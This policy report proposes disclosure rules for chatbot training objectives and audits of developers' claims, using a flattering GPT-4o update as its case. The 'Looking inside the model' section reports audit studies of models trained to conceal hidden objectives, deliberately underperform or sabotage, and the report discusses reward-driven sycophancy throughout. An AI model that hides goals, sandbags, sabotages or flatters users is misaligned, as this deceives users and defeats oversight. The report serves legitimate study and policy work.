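Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials of this test. A list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1%, and asking a language model once, without the repeated search, never found one. If trials are independent, three Obj-Disco trials would find such an objective at least once about 93% of the time. In a smaller comparison, the method succeeded in three of four trials when it used every copy of the model saved during training, but in only one of four when it used just the first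 and last.

This method could disprove a developer's claim to reward only helpfulness if its reward model also rewarded flattery. It could not show whether the reward model had learned to do so from users' clicks or from paid labellers. It would also miss any reward whose scores the developer left out of the files it handed over.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors with full access can also search a model's training data and study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its rewards and conceal that aim, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. The paper contrasts this with a later exercise by other researchers, in which auditors without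 access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

*AuditBench* is a larger follow-up with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

| Tools | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
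| Chat, plus automatically generated passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Access to activations helped less than better questioning. On the models that were easiest to investigate, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. The researchers suggest that agents often follow false leads or fail to turn a clue into the right guess. A more capable investigator might do better.

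Some of the planted behaviours worry critics of engagement metrics. In ordinary chat, the agent reliably found flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond. It found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts, but in 41 of 64 when it also had records of longer automated conversations. Ordinary chat rarely exposed models that praised only one group of users, but the agent found this behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on some of these models when it could make them write the user's side of the conversation. Consumer chatbots don't normally allow this, so a disclosure rule would have to give auditors that access.

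Developers already run audits of this kind. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4 for sycophancy and hidden goals. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of five models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

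This type of audit could disprove a company's claim that its companion chatbot does not try to make users attached to it. Without the training data, the audit could not show whether the company had rewarded attachment or the model had acquired the behavior another way.

### Reading the company's records

Three kinds of record bear directly on what a company did:

- A training configuration is the file of settings for a training run. It normally identifies the data, the reward signals and their weights.
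- An experiment log records what the company measured in each test.
- A launch memo sets out the case for releasing a version.

OpenAI's public account of the HH version of GPT-4o left out the daily return rate. If managers considered that figure, as employees told reporters, an auditor with the logs and memo should have been able to find it.

Records can still mislead an auditor. For example, a configuration may list a reward called "quality" that comes from a model trained to predict which answers bring users back. The auditor therefore has to trace each reward model to the labels it learned from. A company may also have used engagement data to select training examples, as Meta did for its chatbot characters, or trained the model on answers from an older one that was trained for engagement. Goals that managers set only in conversation may leave no record.

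A company's training records could describe a different model from the one it sells. The company could give the regulator a hash of each configuration and model file when it creates the file, which would expose any later change without revealing trade secrets. An auditor could also repeat a short part of the training from one saved copy of the model and check whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. This would expose a configuration that left out a reward if that reward had a noticeable effect during that part of the training.

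### Safeguards that need no technical test

A disclosure rule can also make lying riskier by requiring a named executive to sign each statement, as American law requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. The signer then has a personal reason to question the staff who ran the training. The signature should cover specific claims, because a vague one such as "we put users first" is hard to prove false.

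A duty to keep records prevents a company from deleting the evidence. The rule should specify which files to keep and for how long, and treat a missing file as a violation in its own right. Otherwise a company might accept a small fine for poor record-keeping to avoid a large one for a false statement.

Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a false statement is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable. The maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 would be far too low in that case. If better audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed $100 million.

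Employees know what a vaguely named reward measures, so they can raise the chance of detecting a false disclosure with less effort than any test. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but mainly for reports related to catastrophic risk. A rule on training objectives would need to protect people who report a false disclosure even if they cannot show that it harmed anyone.

### Confirming one claim

Suppose a developer states that "no engagement metric was used as a reward" for its current chatbot. The rule must first define the terms. Time spent and return visits are clearly engagement metrics, but the rule has to say whether proxies such as heart reactions count too. It must also settle whether choosing training examples by engagement counts as a reward. On a broad definition, the auditor would need the following:

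| Evidence | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|
| Configurations and code for every post-training run behind the current version | A reward for session length, return visits or a prediction of either |
| The labels used to train each reward model | Labels based on whether users stayed or came back |
| Rules for selecting training examples | A preference for answers that kept users talking |
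| Instructions to paid labellers | A request to choose the more engaging answer |
| Records for any older model whose answers the company reused | An engagement reward in that model's training |
| Hashes of the model files in use | A mismatch with the files the auditor examined |

The auditor should choose which runs to examine closely and interview the people who carried them out. To help direct the search, the auditor can give the reward model pairs of answers that are identical except that one ends with an invitation to keep chatting. If the reward model usually scores that one higher, the auditor should examine the labels it was trained on, although labellers may simply have liked friendly endings.

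If all the evidence is consistent, the auditor can report finding no engagement reward in the records for a named version up to a given date. The company could still have chosen that version because more users came back to it. To rule that out, the auditor would need a separate statement about the launch decision, along with the A/B test results and the launch memo.

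## The proposed disclosure schemes compared

An auditor can check a statement about rewards or launch metrics only after a developer has made one. Academics, think tanks, legislators and an investment firm have proposed what developers should report. Reward Reports, a voluntary template from 2022, come closest to covering everything from the reward to the release. Only the proposals for social media feeds clearly cover product teams' targets, and no proposal would clearly require a developer to publish the A/B test results behind a launch.

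### Templates for developers

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for systems that change as people use them. The paper argues that even a series of model cards would leave out why a developer chose particular learning algorithms, what the developer expected of them and what evidence would challenge those assumptions.

The template has a field for the performance metrics in the reward and any others the developer used to tune the system. This field would probably include the daily return rate that helped OpenAI choose the HH version of GPT-4o. The developer also lists metrics that it monitors but does not reward, explains how it scaled several rewards into one, and describes known cases of a system gaming its reward. In the last part, the developer sets a date for the next review, names events that would trigger an earlier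 one, and logs each change with the reason for it.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta to fill in the template for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022 that learned from users' feedback. Their questions included whether Meta judged the chatbot by the length of conversations, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its operation.

The developer chooses its own review dates and triggers, so it could pick triggers that an apparently subtle update would never set off. Many of the questions are also open-ended. One company might explain how it engineered its reward with a table of weights, and another with a paragraph about helpfulness. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, presents the reports as a tool for both designers and regulators, but the template has no fixed recipient and no penalty for leaving a field empty.

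Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, put more weight on comparing companies. They found that social media companies chose what went into their own transparency reports and so could include only what suited them. They propose that every AI developer report on the same 100 items, taken from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company that withholds an item would still list it in its report and, where possible, explain why it was withheld.

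They cite the first reports under the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of what fixed items can reveal. The reports showed that X had more than 2,000 content moderators working in English but at most two primary speakers each of Polish, Dutch, Hebrew and several other languages.

Three of the 100 items are "model objectives", "release decision-making" and "feedback summary". The preprint of *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compares the list with six government policies. Only the EU AI Act covered model objectives, and none of the six covered the other two.

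The preprint also includes sample entries drawn from real disclosures. The model objectives entry for Meta's Llama 2 mentions next-word prediction, a fine-tuning objective that applies only to the answers, and a "reward model for RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It does not describe which answers the reward model scores highly, so OpenAI could have written the same words about every version of GPT-4o, whether or not that version flattered users. Bommasani and colleagues caution that their samples show some of the best current practice rather than the most a developer could disclose.

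The index's researchers later compiled reports on individual developers and let the companies check them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) calls these "rudimentary" versions of the proposed reports.

Bommasani and colleagues want regular reports but set no interval. They describe a precedent in American financial reporting, where listed companies file yearly and quarterly reports and a separate notice after a sudden event such as a bankruptcy. A chatbot developer could similarly file a short notice whenever it changed a reward.

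### Rules written for social media feeds

*Better Feeds*, by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls on platforms to publish the input data and weights in their recommender systems, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge product teams. The institute includes the last item because companies reward these teams for short-term gains in use, according to its summary for American policymakers. Publishing the weights would not reveal that incentive.

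Platforms would also have to run holdout experiments, in which a group of users gets no design changes for at least 12 months. Outsiders would see the aggregate results for this group and for everyone else, and an independent auditor would check them.

Two Minnesota bills from March 2026 would have imposed very similar duties, but neither became law. The House version, HF 3980, went to the Commerce Finance and Policy Committee on 5 March, and track.mn's *HF3980* lists no later action. The Senate version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), would have required a platform to post every input to its recommender systems and sort the weights into four groups by importance. Once a year, the platform would also have had to disclose the "high-level objectives, key results, and performance metrics" it uses to evaluate the responsible teams.

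OpenAI's goal of raising daily active users by 5% would fit that description. But the company set the goal in October 2025 and aimed to meet it by the end of that year, so an annual report might have revealed it only after the deadline.

Sorting weights into groups reveals less to rivals, but it can hide a change that matters. In the invented example of the flawed business plan, training favoured the frank answer when thumbs-up had a weight of 0.20 and the flattering answer when it had 0.30. Quality had the larger weight both times, so if the groups depend on rank, the published information would be identical. Cutting the scale into four equal ranges would reveal this change, because 0.20 and 0.30 fall on either side of 0.25. SF 4380 leaves such details to the state's commissioner of commerce.

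The bill does not mention chatbots. It covers systems that use personal data to select or rank "items", whereas a chatbot writes most of its answers itself. The bill might still apply when a chatbot uses stored information about the user to choose products or web pages.

One definition in SF 4380 would suit a chatbot law well. It counts likes and dislikes as engagement and separates them from surveys and stated preferences, which the bill treats as better evidence of what users value. Under that definition, a developer that trained on thumbs-up clicks could not claim to have used no engagement data.

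A holdout experiment on a chatbot would keep some users on an old version for a year. It could show whether a year of updates had left people better off, which a week-long A/B test cannot do. However, the results would combine the effects of many changes and arrive too late to stop a bad update. The developer would also have to pay to run the old model, which might have known faults. SF 4380 would let the commissioner exempt changes that reduce immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue.

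Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, doubt that publishing ranking code and weights would explain much without data on users' behaviour. People may rarely see a type of post with a high weight if few users write such posts. They argue that a good audit could provide most of the benefits of open code and user data without making either public. They also suggest letting outside researchers design experiments on a platform, since many questions about harm concern cause and effect. For a chatbot, researchers could ask the company to train two versions that differ only in the weight on thumbs-up ratings.

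### A statement for each mode

Anderson and colleagues mainly propose an optional chatbot mode for long-term well-being, but they also want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Providers would also publish how often each mode endorses or challenges users, and whether an update makes the mode more affirming in the same test conversations.

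This is the only proposal aimed directly at training for users' approval, and users could understand what providers disclose. But it applies only to providers that market a well-being mode, so a company could avoid the duty by selling the same product as a friend or a general assistant.

It may also be unclear what a mode is optimised for. Suppose a developer creates a "coach" by adding a system prompt that tells a model to challenge the user, but the model was trained on thumbs-up clicks, which rewarded answers that users liked. Anderson and colleagues argue that product design alone will keep conflicting with such training, so an honest statement about the coach would have to cover the underlying model's rewards too.

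They also respond to the objection that measuring well-being over months would require intrusive data collection. They agree that it could, and want users to opt in and companies to collect as little data as possible. They point out that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect users' lives without anyone auditing the effects.

### A conservative think tank's case

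People mainly worried about political bias also support disclosure. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* calls on Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" containing their training objectives, intended values, behavioural targets and any post-training changes that shape the model's answers. Developers of frontier models would also publish results of tests for sycophancy, child safety and political neutrality.

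The institute cites a study in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on a set of political tests. Such results cannot show why the models leaned left, and the institute accepts that source texts, labellers or system prompts could each be responsible. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for developers to disclose how they train their models. The institute's evidence of deliberate bias is weaker. It quotes Altman, who answered a suggestion that ChatGPT favour "better policies" with "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it", but his reply reads more like a joke than a plan.

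The America First Policy Institute expects disclosure to work through customers, who could switch to another chatbot, and through courts, which could compare a company's safeguards with those of its competitors. It gives the example of a lawsuit over a 16-year-old boy's suicide. The suit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing further. The public learned of this only through the litigation.

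Read naturally, the proposal would count a thumbs-up reward as a training objective, but its list does not include launch metrics or team targets. A duty to state "intended values" would also be easier to challenge in an American court than a duty to name signals, because values are closer to opinion than to fact.

### An investor's shorter list

Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, makes the case for a much narrower rule on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. He suggests a fact sheet with items such as these six:

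- the date at which the model's knowledge ends
- its release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on standard benchmarks

The developer of a base model would publish the sheet with each new model and correct it after learning that an important item had changed. None of the sheet's six items concerns users' feedback. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably not have required a new sheet, and the updated model's flattery would not have made any item on the existing sheet wrong unless a benchmark measured it.

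Perault argues that a disclosure duty should be factual, useful to users and cheap for a start-up to meet. A statement that training used thumbs-up clicks arguably meets all three criteria. He would exempt start-ups that fine-tune someone else's open model, because they may not know how the original developer trained it. But he accepts that a rule could require these companies to disclose facts they do know. They know what rewards they used in their own training, so his reasoning allows a longer list of disclosures than he proposes.

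### A think tank against bans on flattery

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose opposes warning labels, government time limits and bans on sycophancy, and supports parental controls, more research and labels on paid content. She does not discuss the disclosure of training objectives.

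Ambrose argues that sycophancy is too vague to regulate because one user may see flattery where another sees politeness. She cites the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer sycophantic models. But in those experiments, the models' agreement also made participants less willing to apologise, so the preference is part of the problem and not good evidence that flattery serves users.

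Her support for labelling paid content could lead to a wider rule than she proposes. A label identifies an advertisement placed in an answer, but only a disclosure about training would reveal that a developer had rewarded the model for steering users towards certain products. Senator Ed Markey has raised the risk of such training in support of a bill to ban advertising in chatbots.

### The attorneys general's demand

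In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, about sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs, as reported in PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). One remedy they listed was to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". Gizmodo notes that such letters have no legal force but can help a state show in a later lawsuit that it had warned a company.

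The attorneys general also wanted outside reviewers to test models before release and publish their findings without needing the company's approval, according to Storyboard18. Companies would publish how long they take to detect and respond to harmful outputs. OpenAI replied that it shared the officials' concerns and was reviewing the letter, California Insider reported.

A rule separating revenue from safety governs how a company makes decisions, so outsiders could check compliance only if they knew who approved a launch and which figures those people saw. A company could also comply with the wording by keeping sales figures away from its safety staff and still base the launch decision on growth, because the return rate that favoured HH measures use, not revenue.

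### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Signals | Weights | Launch metrics | Team targets | Test or experiment results | Recipient | Timing | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reports | Yes | How rewards are scaled | Probably, as tuning metrics | No | Tests before release; understanding of live performance | Users, others affected, regulators | Set by developer | None |
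| Foundation Model Transparency Reports | In general terms | No | Possibly, under release decisions | No | Model tests | Public | Regular; no interval set | None |
| Better Feeds | Yes | Yes | Only long-term value metrics | Metrics used to judge teams | 12-month holdouts | Public; auditor | Continuous experiments | None stated |
| Minnesota bills | Yes | In four groups | Only long-term value metrics | Yes | 12-month holdouts | Public; auditor | Teams and holdouts yearly | None |
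| Statement for each mode | In general terms | No | No | No | Changes in agreement after updates | Users, auditors | After major updates | Providers marketing a well-being mode |
| America First specification | Training objectives | No | No | No | Sycophancy, safety and neutrality tests | Public | Not stated | Largest developers; frontier developers for tests |
| AI Model Facts | No | No | No | No | Standard benchmarks | Public | Each base model, plus corrections | None, but fine-tuners exempt |
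| Attorneys general's letter | No | No | No | No | Outside reviewers' findings | Public | Tests before release | 13 named companies |

The gap in launch metrics probably exists because the AI proposals were mostly based on model cards and safety tests, which describe a finished model, while *Better Feeds* and the Minnesota bills concern feeds that companies adjust continually. A chatbot developer both trains a model and picks one of several versions by watching what users do. Minnesota's existing law on product experiments comes closer to covering that choice than any of these schemes.

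### Small developers and open-weight models

Perault mainly argues that the cost of disclosure weighs more heavily on small companies. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none. If a report costs $100,000 to prepare, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion but 5% for one earning $2 million. Bommasani and colleagues agree that social media reports have been expensive and admit that they did not count the cost of their own scheme. They hope a single report could satisfy several governments.

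Listing the training signals and their weights should take little extra work, because a developer of any size already needs a file of these settings to train a model. Yearly audits and holdout experiments are much more expensive, and a small company may have too few users to learn anything from a holdout. By the standard formula, detecting a rise in the daily return rate from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 people in each group.

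Penalties can matter more than the cost of writing a report. SF 4380 has no size threshold and would entitle each affected user to at least $5,000 per violation. A platform with 2,000 users in Minnesota could therefore owe $10 million for one missing disclosure, which might put a small company out of business.

A revenue threshold would solve that problem but exempt many companion apps, where the risk of emotional dependence may be highest. A threshold based on the number of users would cover popular apps that earn little, but it would exempt small apps, which can still harm their users. A shorter form for small companies would keep them covered at a lower cost.

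Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need somewhat different disclosure rules. The original developer often cannot see how people use the model in other companies' products, so it may have no return rates to report, but it does know the rewards it used in training. A company that fine-tunes the model knows what it added and which user data it collected. Each company could therefore report its own part.

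Open models make disclosure easier in one respect. A downloaded file does not change, so a report on its training stays accurate, whereas a statement about ChatGPT may be out of date within months. Bommasani and colleagues suggest attaching the report wherever people obtain the model, such as the hosting site Hugging Face, so that companies building on the model see it. People with the file still need the report, because they cannot tell from the numbers inside a model which rewards produced them.

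### A disclosure form for the April 2025 update

The form below combines fields from several of the schemes and applies them to the flattering version of GPT-4o. The entries come from OpenAI's statements and later reporting.

| Field | Entry | First public |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | GPT-4o update, fully released on 25 April 2025 | At release |
| Main changes | User feedback, memory, fresher data, new system prompt | After release |
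| Reward signals | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks (new); a primary signal that OpenAI has not described | 2 May 2025 |
| Other user data in training | Choices between two answers, for GPT-4o generally; role in this update unknown | December 2025 |
| Weights, scales and combining rule | **Unknown** | – |
| Metrics behind the launch | Users' ratings and preferences; daily return rate | May 2025; return rate in November |
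| A/B test results | Users preferred this version and returned more often; size of the differences unknown | May 2025; return rate in November |
| Other versions tested on users | A handful; full results unknown | November 2025 |
| Sycophancy test | None before launch | 2 May 2025 |
| Staff concerns | Some testers said the model felt off; staff discussed sycophancy on Slack | May 2025; Slack discussion in November |
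| Person who approved the launch | **Unknown** | – |
| Score required for release | **Unknown** | – |
| Product team's targets at the time | **Unknown** | – |
| Conditions for withdrawal | **Unknown** | – |

Five of the 14 fields are still blank, and only the first had a clear entry on release day. OpenAI could have completed nearly all of them beforehand, because they describe its own training, tests and decisions.

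The entry on sycophancy tests would have been the clearest warning. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so a reader who saw a new reward for users' approval, with "none" listed under sycophancy tests, would have had good reason to ask for a test. Specialists could also have drawn on the simulations of training on user feedback that Williams and colleagues published in 2024. The reward on its own would have meant less to most readers, who might have taken it as a sign that the company was listening to its users.

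The staff concerns could also have been a warning, but only if OpenAI had described them fully. The company has said its testers were worried about tone and style, and a form that repeated this would have sounded harmless. An entry recording that staff had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy would have been much harder to dismiss.

The A/B test results showed that users liked the model and came back more often. These results might have reassured readers who did not know that testers had objected and that nobody had measured flattery. The weight on thumbs-up would have helped only readers who also had the previous version's weight and the scale of each score.

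Publication on release day would have been too late to help much, because users noticed the flattery themselves and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. A form could have helped more only if someone who could delay the launch, or at least test the model, had received it before release. The annual disclosures in the Minnesota bills would have come far too late, and the *AI Model Facts* sheet would probably have stayed the same. The outside reviewers proposed by the attorneys general might have caught the problem if the company had treated a supposedly subtle update as a release.

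A form might have been more useful for GG, the milder but still sycophantic version that OpenAI brought back and kept as the default after the publicity faded. Almost every field for that version would still be blank, including its score on any test of flattery when OpenAI decided to keep it.
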